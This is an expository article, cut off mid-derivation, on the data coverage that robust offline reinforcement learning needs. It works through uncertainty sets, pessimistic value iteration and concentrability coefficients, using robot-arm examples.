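# Worst-case data coverage in robust offline reinforcement learning

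## Offline data, the nominal model and robust decision processes

Robust offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a fixed log of past decisions to find a rule for acting that still works when the environment differs somewhat from the one behind the log. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, acts step by step and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Most such agents learn by trial and error. An offline algorithm learns only from existing records, usually because trials would be too expensive or dangerous. The robust version is harder still, because it scores a rule by its worst result over a set of environments close to the recorded one. Much of the theory is about what the log must contain for an algorithm to find such a rule.

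### The decision process and its data

The usual mathematical framework is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, in which an episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and earns a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action. $P$ without arguments denotes all the transition probabilities together, and "model" in this literature usually means such a $P$. Theorists mostly treat the rewards as known, so only $P$ must be learned.

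A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Its value function is the expected total reward from a given state to the end of the episode,

$$V_h^{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_h(s_h,a_h)+r_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})+\dots+r_H(s_H,a_H)\;\big|\;s_h=s,\ \pi,\ P\big],$$

and $V_1^{\pi,P}(\mu)$ is the average of the first-step values when the starting state comes from a distribution $\mu$. Nobody has to enumerate whole episodes to compute it. Value functions obey the Bellman equation: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to. One can therefore start at the last step, where no later rewards remain, and work backwards.

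The occupancy of a policy is the probability that it is at a given state and action at a given step:

$$d_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)=\Pr\big(s_h=s,\ a_h=a \;\big|\; s_1\sim\mu,\ \pi,\ P\big).$$

Both superscripts matter. A different policy leads the agent to different states, and so can the same policy in a different model.

In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022), the data consist of $K$ independent episodes. A behaviour policy $\pi^b$ chose the actions, and an environment with transition probabilities $P^0$, the nominal model, produced the next states. The behaviour policy might be a clinician's habits, an old controller or a person steering a robot by hand, and the algorithm does not need to know it. The starting states in the data may also come from a different distribution than $\mu$. How often a state-action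 pair tends to appear at step $h$ depends on its occupancy in the data, $d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}$. A pair with occupancy 0.001 at some step appears there about five times in 5,000 episodes, while one with occupancy zero never appears there, however large $K$ is.

### From the simulator to the robot

A policy learned from such a log may be deployed in an environment that does not follow $P^0$. Sometimes the environment has changed since the data were recorded. Robotics is an especially clear example, because engineers often collect data in a physics simulator and then run the learned policy on a real machine.

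*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys why simulations differ from the real environment. Most simulators assume perfectly rigid bodies, simplify contact and friction, and leave out the voltage drop of a battery under load. Even where the physics is right, the masses and friction values may be wrong. The survey defines the "dynamics gap" as the divergence between simulated and real next-state distributions, averaged over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. These may not be the ones that occur often in simulation.

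*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compares the same trained policies in a simulator and on a cheap real robot arm, starting from matched layouts. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T model fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations put a single object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes and 3 of 9 real ones. Hickok attributes the low real success on bin tasks largely to the real plastic bin being much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm displaces it more easily. Nine episodes is a small sample, but all five policies did worse on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Their ranking did not change. A nominal model can therefore give inaccurate success rates but still rank policies correctly. Robust methods are meant for situations where one would rather not rely on the ranking being correct.

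In the decision process, the lighter bin changes the entries of $P$ that give the probability of a displaced bin after a clumsy movement, but not the states, actions or rewards.

### The uncertainty set

A robust analysis replaces the single model $P^0$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)$, which contains every model within radius $\rho$ of the nominal one. "Within" needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on the theory, define the two that matter most here. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over next states they come to

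$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-q(s')|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}.$$

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn $q$ into $p$. A TV ball of radius 0.2 around a distribution contains every distribution reachable by moving at most 20 percentage points of probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of $p$ to $q$, and it is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has none under $q$. Shi and Chi put the nominal distribution in the second slot, so a KL ball contains no model that can reach next states with zero nominal probability, whereas a TV ball may contain many. Nilim and El Ghaoui consider both orders in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and the restriction disappears when the nominal distribution is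 in the first slot.

The sets also need a shape. The standard choice is a product of separate balls,

$$\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)=\bigotimes_{h,s,a}\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a}),\qquad \mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a})=\big\{p:\ D(p,P^0_{h,s,a})\le\rho\big\},$$

where $P^0_{h,s,a}$ is the nominal next-state distribution after action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $D(p,q)$ is $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ or $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. This property is $(s,a)$-rectangularity: each state-action pair has its own perturbation, and the perturbation at one pair puts no limit on the perturbation at another.

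A light bin is light throughout an episode, but a rectangular set also includes models that match no actual bin, in which the bin slides at step 3 and stands firm at step 4. Such models are accepted for computational reasons. Nilim and El Ghaoui compare an environment that fixes its transition probabilities once with one that may change them at every step. The fixed version "seems to be hard to solve", while the changing version can be solved by backward recursion. The changing version's worst case is at least as bad, so it gives a safe bound on the fixed one. Iyengar proved that with rectangularity all the main results of dynamic programming, the backward method described above, have robust counterparts. Other sets, such as the $d$-rectangular sets for linear models, link the perturbations of different state-action pairs.

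### The robust value and one backup

The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over the set, and the optimal robust policy $\pi^\star$ is the one that makes this lowest value as high as possible:

$$V_h^{\pi,\rho}(s)=\inf\big\{V_h^{\pi,P}(s):\ P\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)\big\},\qquad V_h^{\star,\rho}(s)=\max_\pi V_h^{\pi,\rho}(s).$$

At least one deterministic policy attains the maximum from every state at once. Its values satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

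$$Q_h^{\star,\rho}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\inf\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}(s'):\ p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a})\Big\},\qquad V_h^{\star,\rho}(s)=\max_a Q_h^{\star,\rho}(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\star,\rho}=0$. Here $Q_h^{\star,\rho}(s,a)$ is the robust value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The only departure from the ordinary equation is the infimum, which picks the worst next-state distribution in the ball. When $\rho=0$ the ball shrinks to the nominal distribution and the ordinary equation returns.

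Applying the equation once, at one state and action, is called a "backup". Suppose a robot arm is holding a toy above a bin and can let go now. Letting go earns no immediate reward, and the backward pass has already produced robust values for the next step. The TV radius is 0.2.

| Next state | Robust value | Probability under $P^0$ | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy in the bin | 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
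| Toy on the table | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Bin knocked over | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the nominal probabilities, the average is $0.70\times4+0.15\times2+0.15\times0=3.1$. The worst distribution in the ball has 0.2 less probability on the best next state and 0.2 more on the worst, which lowers the average to $0.50\times4+0.15\times2+0.35\times0=2.3$. Moving the 0.2 from the middle state instead would lower the average by only 2 per unit of probability, rather than 4. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) describes TV sets the same way, with the permitted probability moving to a least favourable state.

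Computers do not need to search through distributions to find this number. Chen and colleagues give an equivalent formula with a single unknown, a cap $\alpha$ on the next-step values $V$:

$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^0_{h,s,a}(s')\min\{V(s'),\alpha\}-\rho\,\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from the lowest to the highest value of $V$. In the example the best cap is $\alpha=4$, which gives $3.1-0.2\times4=2.3$ again.

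Suppose the arm can also lower the toy slowly, which under $P^0$ leads with certainty to a state worth 3. Under the nominal probabilities, letting go has the higher value, 3.1 against 3. Under the robust backup, slow lowering has the higher value, 2.4 against 2.3, because the backup moves 0.2 of its probability from a state worth 3 to one worth 0, whereas for letting go it moves 0.2 from a state worth 4 to one worth 0. The optimal robust policy can thus choose different actions from the ordinary optimal policy.

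The 2.4 also depends on assigning probability 0.2 to a knocked-over bin after slow lowering, an outcome with probability zero under the simulator's $P^0$. Shi and Chi's KL ball excludes that outcome, so slow lowering would keep its full 3. Even where both measures are finite, the radii are not interchangeable. The worst-case column of the table is 0.2 from the nominal column in TV and about 0.13 in KL.

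An algorithm that learns from data returns some policy $\hat\pi$, usually not exactly $\pi^\star$. Its suboptimality gap is

$$V_1^{\star,\rho}(\mu)-V_1^{\hat\pi,\rho}(\mu),$$

and the aim is to bring this below a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$ with as few episodes as possible. The gap compares one worst case with another. If the deployed environment lies inside the uncertainty set, $\hat\pi$ earns on average at least its robust value there. If the real bin is lighter than $\rho$ allows for, that guarantee lapses.

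### Sampling error and deliberate perturbation

In practice, the probabilities in the table (0.70, 0.15 and 0.15) are unknown. An algorithm computes an estimate $\hat P^0$ from counts in the log and centres the uncertainty set on it. The algorithm then faces both uncertainty about the estimated model and uncertainty about the environment, which Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) separate in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

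More data reduce the sampling error about $P^0$. If the next-step values are given and lie between 0 and 4, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, puts the estimate of the expected value 3.1 within 0.54 of the truth with 95% confidence after 100 recorded drops, and within 0.054 after 10,000. The 0.8 gap between 3.1 and 2.3 does not shrink with more data. Someone who knew $P^0$ exactly would still compute 2.3, because $\rho$ describes how far the deployed environment may depart from the recorded one, and another million simulated episodes would provide no information about the weight of a real bin.

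The uncertainty set and sampling error are easy to confuse because the same mathematics has been used for both. Nilim and El Ghaoui use the set to represent estimation error. They build it from the likelihood of the observed transitions, and at a given confidence level a set of this kind shrinks as observations accumulate. In the distributionally robust problem, the designer fixes $\rho$ in advance, and it does not change as data accumulate. Offline algorithms usually handle sampling error separately through pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from value estimates where data are sparse.

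Extra episodes from the same source also improve the estimates only at the states and actions they reach. The 2.3 and the 2.4 both depend on the zero in the last row of the table, which is the value of a knocked-over bin. An algorithm can learn that value only from records of what happens after a bin falls. Suppose the behaviour policy always lowered its toys slowly and nothing else in the simulator knocked the bin over. The log would then contain no such records, yet under the worst model in the TV set, even the slow arm reaches that state one time in five. Theorists measure how well a log matches a policy with a number called the concentrability coefficient, but before computing it one has to decide which states and actions the data must contain.

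## Why ordinary offline learning needs coverage under one model only

When $\rho=0$, the policy will run in the same environment that produced the log. The log then needs to cover essentially only the states and actions that the ordinary optimal policy $\pi^\star$ visits in $P^0$, and data can be thin or missing everywhere else. Here $V_h^\star$ is short for the policy's value function $V_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}$.

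### From every policy to one

Most guarantees from before 2020 needed much more coverage. Some assumed that every state-action pair has at least a minimum occupancy in the data. Others assumed that the data match the occupancy of every candidate policy up to a fixed factor. Jiang and Xie (2025) call this condition all-policy coverage in their survey, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, and give an example where no log of reasonable size is enough. Suppose there are two actions and 20 steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The last step then has $2^{20}$ state-action pairs, about a million, so under any behaviour policy at least one pair has an occupancy of about one in a million or less. A policy that always takes the actions leading to that pair reaches it with probability 1.

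The demand arose because the algorithms estimated the value of each action and took the action with the highest estimate. The resulting policy $\hat\pi$ can go wrong because the estimates are too low for the actions of $\pi^\star$, or because they are too high for the actions $\hat\pi$ takes instead. Ruling out overestimates requires data on whatever $\hat\pi$ visits. Theorists could not know this before seeing the log, so they assumed data on every policy that $\hat\pi$ might turn out to be. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this overestimation error "spurious correlation" because the same log determines both the errors and the policy, and the policy tends to pick actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

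Chen and colleagues give an example with one state, one step and two actions. Action 1 earns 1 on average and action 2 earns 0, and each recorded reward has Gaussian noise of variance 1. All but one of the $N$ records are of action 1. When $N$ is large, an algorithm that compares averages still picks action 2 about 16% of the time, because the single noisy record of action 2 exceeds 1 that often. Although the log consists almost entirely of the optimal action, the expected loss stays above 0.075 however long the log gets.

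Pessimism fixes this by subtracting a penalty from each average. Chen and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\log(4A/\delta)/N_a}$, where $A$ is the number of actions, $N_a$ is the number of records of action $a$, and $\delta$ is the acceptable failure probability. With $N=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is about 0.1 for action 1 and 3.2 for action 2. Action 2 now wins only if its one record exceeds about 4.1, which happens in roughly one log in 45,000. An excellent action with a single record would lose in the same way, so the log still has to contain enough records of the best action.

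### The bound, step by step

With $H$ steps the penalty goes into every backup. Jin and colleagues call the method pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). Write $PV$ for the expected next-step value $\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')$. Starting from $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and working backwards, the algorithm computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\max\big\{r_h(s,a)+\hat P^0_{h,s,a}\hat V_{h+1}-b_h(s,a),\,0\big\},\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a),$$

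and $\hat\pi$ takes the maximising action. The proof needs one condition, that the penalties dominate the estimation errors:

$$\big|(\hat P^0_{h,s,a}-P^0_{h,s,a})\hat V_{h+1}\big|\le b_h(s,a)\quad\text{for all } h,s,a.$$

A concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's allows a small $b_h$ where there are many records. If there are none, $b_h=H$ is enough, because all values lie between 0 and $H$.

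Under this condition, $\hat V_h$ never exceeds the true value of $\hat\pi$. Suppose this holds at step $h+1$. If $\hat Q_h(s,a)=0$ there is nothing to prove, since rewards are never negative. Otherwise the penalty cancels any overestimate, and

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a)+P^0_{h,s,a}\hat V_{h+1}\le r_h(s,a)+P^0_{h,s,a}V_{h+1}^{\hat\pi,P^0}.$$

The right-hand side is the true value of taking $a$ and then following $\hat\pi$, so the claim also holds at step $h$. The suboptimality gap $V_1^\star-V_1^{\hat\pi,P^0}$ is therefore at most $V_1^\star-\hat V_1$, and it no longer matters which states $\hat\pi$ visits.

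What remains is how far $\hat V$ can fall below $V^\star$. Let $a^\star$ be the action of $\pi^\star$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Since $\hat V_h(s)$ is a maximum over actions, it is at least $\hat Q_h(s,a^\star)$, so

$$\hat V_h(s)\ge r_h(s,a^\star)+P^0_{h,s,a^\star}\hat V_{h+1}-2b_h(s,a^\star).$$

One $b_h$ is the penalty itself, and the other allows for an estimate that was already too low. The ordinary Bellman equation gives $V_h^\star(s)=r_h(s,a^\star)+P^0_{h,s,a^\star}V_{h+1}^\star$. Subtracting,

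$$V_h^\star(s)-\hat V_h(s)\le P^0_{h,s,a^\star}\big(V_{h+1}^\star-\hat V_{h+1}\big)+2b_h(s,a^\star).$$

The difference at step $h$ is at most the average difference at the next state, plus two penalties. That next state is where $\pi^\star$ goes in $P^0$. Applying the inequality again at each later step, and averaging over the starting states, gives

$$V_1^\star(\mu)-V_1^{\hat\pi,P^0}(\mu)\le 2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}}\big[b_h(s,a)\big].$$

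If the penalties along the optimal policy's path average 0.01 and there are 20 steps, the learned policy is at most 0.4 short of optimal, whatever the penalties are elsewhere.

Only one transition model, $P^0$, appears in the bound because an ordinary backup is linear in the next-step values. This gives $P^0V^\star-P^0\hat V=P^0(V^\star-\hat V)$, so the difference propagates through $P^0$ alone. A robust backup contains an infimum, and $V^\star$ and $\hat V$ can have different worst-case distributions, so the robust analysis ends up with a supremum over models.

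### Single-policy concentrability

The bound becomes a sample size once one knows how many records there are where $\pi^\star$ goes. The single-policy concentrability coefficient compares the two occupancies at their worst point:

$$C^\star=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}(s,a)},\qquad \text{with } 0/0=0.$$

It is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy itself and start from the same states. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a clipped version, which replaces the numerator by $1/S$ wherever it is larger than that, $S$ being the number of states:

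$$C^\star_{\text{clipped}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the robot arm with the toy and the bin has ten states, and that its occupancies at some step are as follows.

| State and action | Optimal policy in $P^0$ | Data | Ratio | Clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy held, lower it slowly | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Toy on the table, pick it up | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 5 |
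| Toy in the bin, move away | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toy held, throw it | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Bin knocked over, set it upright | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal policy handles the toy on the table 30% of the time, but the data do so only 2% of the time. If no other step is less well covered, $C^\star$ is therefore 15 and the clipped coefficient is 5. Nearly half the data show throws, which are wasted but harmless because the optimal policy never makes them. The knocked-over bin has no records, but it adds nothing to the coefficient because $\pi^\star$ never reaches it in $P^0$.

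A rough calculation shows how $C^\star$ enters the sample size. With $K$ episodes, a pair has about $K d_h^{\pi^b,P^0}(s,a)$ records, which is at least $K d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}(s,a)/C^\star$. A Hoeffding penalty is about $H$ divided by the square root of the number of records. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and writing $d^\star_h(s)$ for the occupancy of $\pi^\star$ at state $s$ and its chosen action, the average penalty at step $h$ is at most

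$$\sum_s d^\star_h(s)\,H\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{K\,d^\star_h(s)}}=H\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{K}}\sum_s\sqrt{d^\star_h(s)}\le H\sqrt{\frac{SC^\star}{K}}.$$

Summing over $H$ steps gives a gap of order $H^2\sqrt{SC^\star/K}$, so $K$ must be of order $H^4SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$. The clipped coefficient gives the same result up to a factor of two. States with occupancy below $1/S$ contribute as before, and the others contribute a total of at most $H\sqrt{SC^\star_{\text{clipped}}/K}$ because their occupancies sum to at most 1.

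Clipping matters most when the data are spread evenly. With ten states, two actions and uniform data, each state-action pair has occupancy 0.05. If $\pi^\star$ is always at one pair, then $C^\star=20$ but $C^\star_{\text{clipped}}=2$. The factor $SC^\star$ in the sample size is 200, and clipping reduces it to $SC^\star_{\text{clipped}}=20$, the number of state-action pairs.

Li and colleagues removed one factor of $H$ from the rough calculation by basing the penalty on the estimated variance of the next-step values instead of their largest possible range. These variances cannot be large at every step, because the total reward never exceeds $H$. Their bound is $H^4SC^\star_{\text{clipped}}/\varepsilon^2$ individual transitions, or $H^3SC^\star_{\text{clipped}}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. It holds for every accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. A 2021 algorithm had achieved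 a comparable rate with $C^\star$, but only for logs of more than about $H^9SC^\star$ transitions, which is a billion times $SC^\star$ when $H=10$. Neither algorithm takes the coefficient as an input.

No algorithm can do better in general, since Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. Chen and colleagues prove one in terms of $C^\star$ for the discounted setting, which has no last step and gives later rewards less weight. Every state in their construction has two actions, and in all states except one, the better action is slightly more likely to keep the agent where the rewards are high. The policy starts in these states, but they make up only about $1/C^\star$ of the data. To do well, a learner must identify the better action in most of them from few records of each. The dependence on $C^\star$ is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, though a particular log with a large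 $C^\star$ may still be easy to learn from.

### When the coefficient is infinite

$C^\star$ is infinite if $\pi^\star$ has positive occupancy at a state-action pair that the behaviour policy never reaches. Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that "consistent policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions" in this case. This is true if "consistent policy improvement" means getting arbitrarily close to the optimum. Suppose one action always earns ½, and the other, which never appears in the log, either always earns 0 or always earns 1. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule for choosing an action loses at least ¼ on average in one of them, however many records the log contains.

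It is too strong if "improvement" means doing better than the behaviour policy. The derivation above still works if we replace $\pi^\star$ with any other policy and use that policy's occupancy in the bound. Jiang and Xie make the same point for large state spaces: a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover. In the robot arm example, if we treat the next-state values of 4, 2 and 0 as ordinary values, letting go of the toy is worth 3.1 and lowering it slowly is worth 3. Suppose half the log shows slow lowering, the other half shows throws worth 1, and the arm never simply lets go. The coefficient is infinite, and no amount of such data will show that letting go is worth 3.1. The behaviour policy earns 2 on average, but with enough data a pessimistic algorithm will choose slow lowering and earn 3.

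The coefficient can also be infinite because of a pair that hardly matters. Suppose $\pi^\star$ reaches a single unrecorded pair with probability 0.001 in a 20-step task. The penalty there is at most 20, so the pair adds at most $2\times0.001\times20=0.04$ to the bound on the gap, while the total reward can be as high as 20. The sum of penalties weights the pair by its small probability, but the maximum ratio is infinite whenever that probability is above zero.

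### Linear models and feature directions

Counting visits is hopeless when the state is a camera image, because the same image almost never occurs twice. One needs some way of using records of one state to learn about another. A linear Markov decision process provides one through a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ entries and length at most 1. (Here $d$ without superscripts is a dimension and has nothing to do with occupancy.) Rewards and transitions are linear in the features:

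$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h^0(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\nu_{h,i}(s').$$

The vector $\theta_h$ and the functions $\nu_{h,i}$ are unknown. In the easiest case to picture, each $\nu_{h,i}$ is a probability distribution over next states, and the features are the proportions in which to mix them. For any next-step value function $V$, the backup $r_h(s,a)+P^0_{h,s,a}V$ is also linear in $\phi(s,a)$, so the algorithm has only $d$ weights to estimate at each step, however many states there are.

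PEVI estimates them by ridge regression, that is, least squares with a small term that keeps the weights from becoming too large. It regresses the observed reward plus $\hat V_{h+1}$ at the observed next state on the features. How precise the result is depends on the matrix

$$\Lambda_h=I+\sum_{k=1}^K\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)\,\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)^\top,$$

where $k$ numbers the episodes and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\Lambda_h$ is usually called the feature covariance matrix, although it is a sum and not an average. The penalty is

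$$b_h(s,a)=\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

Jin and colleagues prove that with $\beta$ of order $dH$, up to a logarithm, these penalties dominate the estimation errors with high probability. The general bound then gives

$$V_1^\star(\mu)-V_1^{\hat\pi,P^0}(\mu)\le 2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\pi^\star,P^0}}\big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\big].$$

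The expectation is again over the optimal policy in $P^0$, but it no longer matters whether the log contains the same states. Suppose $d=2$, one distribution describes how a soft toy lands and the other how a hard toy lands. The log has 99 drops of soft toys, with features $(1,0)$, and 24 of hard toys, with features $(0,1)$. $\Lambda_h$ is then diagonal with entries 100 and 25, and the penalties are $0.10\beta$ for soft toys and $0.20\beta$ for hard ones. A half-soft toy that the arm has never dropped has features $(½,½)$ and penalty

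$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{25}}\approx0.11\beta,$$

which is lower than for the hard toys with their 24 records. If the log had no hard toys, the penalty for the half-soft toy would be about $0.50\beta$, and a million more soft toys would leave it there. What the log must cover is the directions in which the optimal policy's feature vectors point. A state-action pair without records is harmless if its features are a combination of well-recorded ones.

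If the optimal policy drops only half-soft toys, $C^\star$ is infinite for this log. Jiang and Xie replace the ratio of occupancies by one for directions,

$$\max_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_{\pi^\star}u}{u^\top\Sigma_b u},$$

where $\Sigma_{\pi^\star}$ and $\Sigma_b$ are the averages of $\phi\phi^\top$ under the optimal policy and in the data. In the toy example this is about 1.6. They also describe a pessimistic method that needs only the average feature vector of $\pi^\star$ to be in a well-recorded direction. It assigns each policy the lowest value among all value functions that fit the data. A literal implementation would have to search through all the policies, which is usually infeasible.

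Feature coverage includes the earlier kind of coverage as a special case. If every state-action pair has its own coordinate, then $d$ is the number of pairs, $\Lambda_h$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the visit counts plus one, and the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of visits to $(s,a)$. Records of one pair don't help estimate another, so every pair that $\pi^\star$ visits needs its own records.

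When $\Lambda_h$ grows in proportion to $K$ in the directions that $\pi^\star$ uses, Jin and colleagues obtain a gap of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, up to logarithms. They get the same rate for logs that cover every feature direction well, so the extra coverage does not improve the rate in this analysis. They also show that for any algorithm there are a linear process and a dataset on which the expected ratio of its gap to $\sum_h\mathbb{E}[\|\phi\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}]$ is at least a constant. PEVI's upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $\beta$, roughly $dH$.

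Jin and colleagues call their guarantee "assumption-free" because it assumes no particular coverage. The bound is valid for any log, but if an important direction is missing from the log, the bound may exceed $H$ and so guarantee nothing. They still assume that the recorded next states come from the same decision process in which the policy will be evaluated. A robust policy has to do well in other models too, but all the data still come from $P^0$.

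## How robustness extends the coverage requirement to the whole uncertainty set

When $\rho>0$, a state that almost never occurs in the log can determine how good the learned policy is. In a three-step example, the start leads to a good state G with probability 0.999 and to a bad state B with probability 0.001. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The agent always succeeds from G. At B it chooses between two actions. The right one succeeds with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.4, and the behaviour policy tries both equally often. To keep the arithmetic simple, only the first transition is uncertain, and it can be any distribution over G and B within TV distance 0.2 of the nominal one.

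In $P^0$, a policy that takes the wrong action at B loses $0.001\times0.5=0.0005$. The worst model moves 0.2 of the probability from G to B, so the same policy loses $0.201\times0.5=0.1005$. The optimal robust policy has a robust value of 0.980, compared with 0.879 for the mistaken policy.

The log still comes from $P^0$, so 10,000 episodes contain about ten visits to B, or five records of each action. If the learner picks the action with the better results in the log and breaks ties at random, five records of each lead to the wrong choice about 4% of the time. To keep the expected gap at or below 0.001, the learner needs no records of B in the ordinary problem, because always choosing wrongly there gives a gap of only 0.0005. In the robust problem, the chance of a wrong choice has to be below 1%. Ten records of each action reduce it to about 0.5%, but collecting them takes about 20,000 episodes.

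The occupancies at the second step show where the difficulty comes from.

| State and action | Data | $\pi^\star$ in $P^0$ | $\pi^\star$, largest in the set | Ordinary ratio | Robust ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1.001 |
| B, right action | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 2 | 402 |
| B, wrong action | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust ratio of 402 is the product of 2 and 201. The factor of 2 arises because the behaviour policy takes the right action only half the time, and the factor of 201 because B is 201 times as likely in the worst model as in the recorded one. Better demonstrations would remove only the factor of 2. If $\pi^\star$ had produced the log, the ordinary coefficient would be 1, but the robust ratio would still be 201. Shi and Chi likewise attribute the difficulty of robust offline learning to mismatches between policies and between environments.

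### The error recursion

Pessimistic value iteration carries over to the robust problem if the robust backup replaces the ordinary one. Starting from $\hat V_{H+1}=0$, the algorithm computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(\hat P^0_{h,s,a})}p\hat V_{h+1}-b_h(s,a),\,0\Big\},\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a),$$

where $p\hat V$ is the average of $\hat V$ under $p$, and $\hat\pi$ again takes the maximising action. Shi and Chi call this algorithm DRVI-LCB, for distributionally robust value iteration with lower confidence bounds. The penalties must satisfy

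$$\Big|\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(\hat P^0_{h,s,a})}p\hat V_{h+1}-\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a})}p\hat V_{h+1}\Big|\le b_h(s,a).$$

Both balls have radius $\rho$, so the penalty only has to allow for error in the centre. Lowering the next-step values cannot raise a worst-case average, so the induction from the ordinary case shows that $\hat V_h$ never exceeds the robust value of $\hat\pi$. The suboptimality gap is therefore at most $V_1^{\star,\rho}-\hat V_1$, and this bound again holds whichever states $\hat\pi$ visits.

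The difference from the ordinary analysis comes in the next step. Let $a^\star$ be the action of $\pi^\star$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Using the robust Bellman equation for $V^{\star,\rho}$ and the penalty condition for $\hat V$,

$$V_h^{\star,\rho}(s)-\hat V_h(s)\le\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a^\star})}pV_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}-\inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0_{h,s,a^\star})}p\hat V_{h+1}+2b_h(s,a^\star).$$

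Let $\tilde P_{h,s,a^\star}$ be the distribution that attains the second infimum, the one that is worst for the estimated values. The second infimum then equals $\tilde P_{h,s,a^\star}\hat V_{h+1}$. The first is at most $\tilde P_{h,s,a^\star}V_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}$, since an infimum is no larger than the value at any one member of the ball. Hence

$$V_h^{\star,\rho}(s)-\hat V_h(s)\le\tilde P_{h,s,a^\star}\big(V_{h+1}^{\star,\rho}-\hat V_{h+1}\big)+2b_h(s,a^\star).$$

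Putting the distribution that is worst for the true values $V^{\star,\rho}$ into the second infimum gives a lower bound on the difference instead of the needed upper bound. That distribution would otherwise be the more natural choice, because it does not depend on the log.

Rectangularity allows a separate choice at every step and state, so all these worst distributions together form a single model $\tilde P$ in $\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)$. Repeating the inequality for each later step gives

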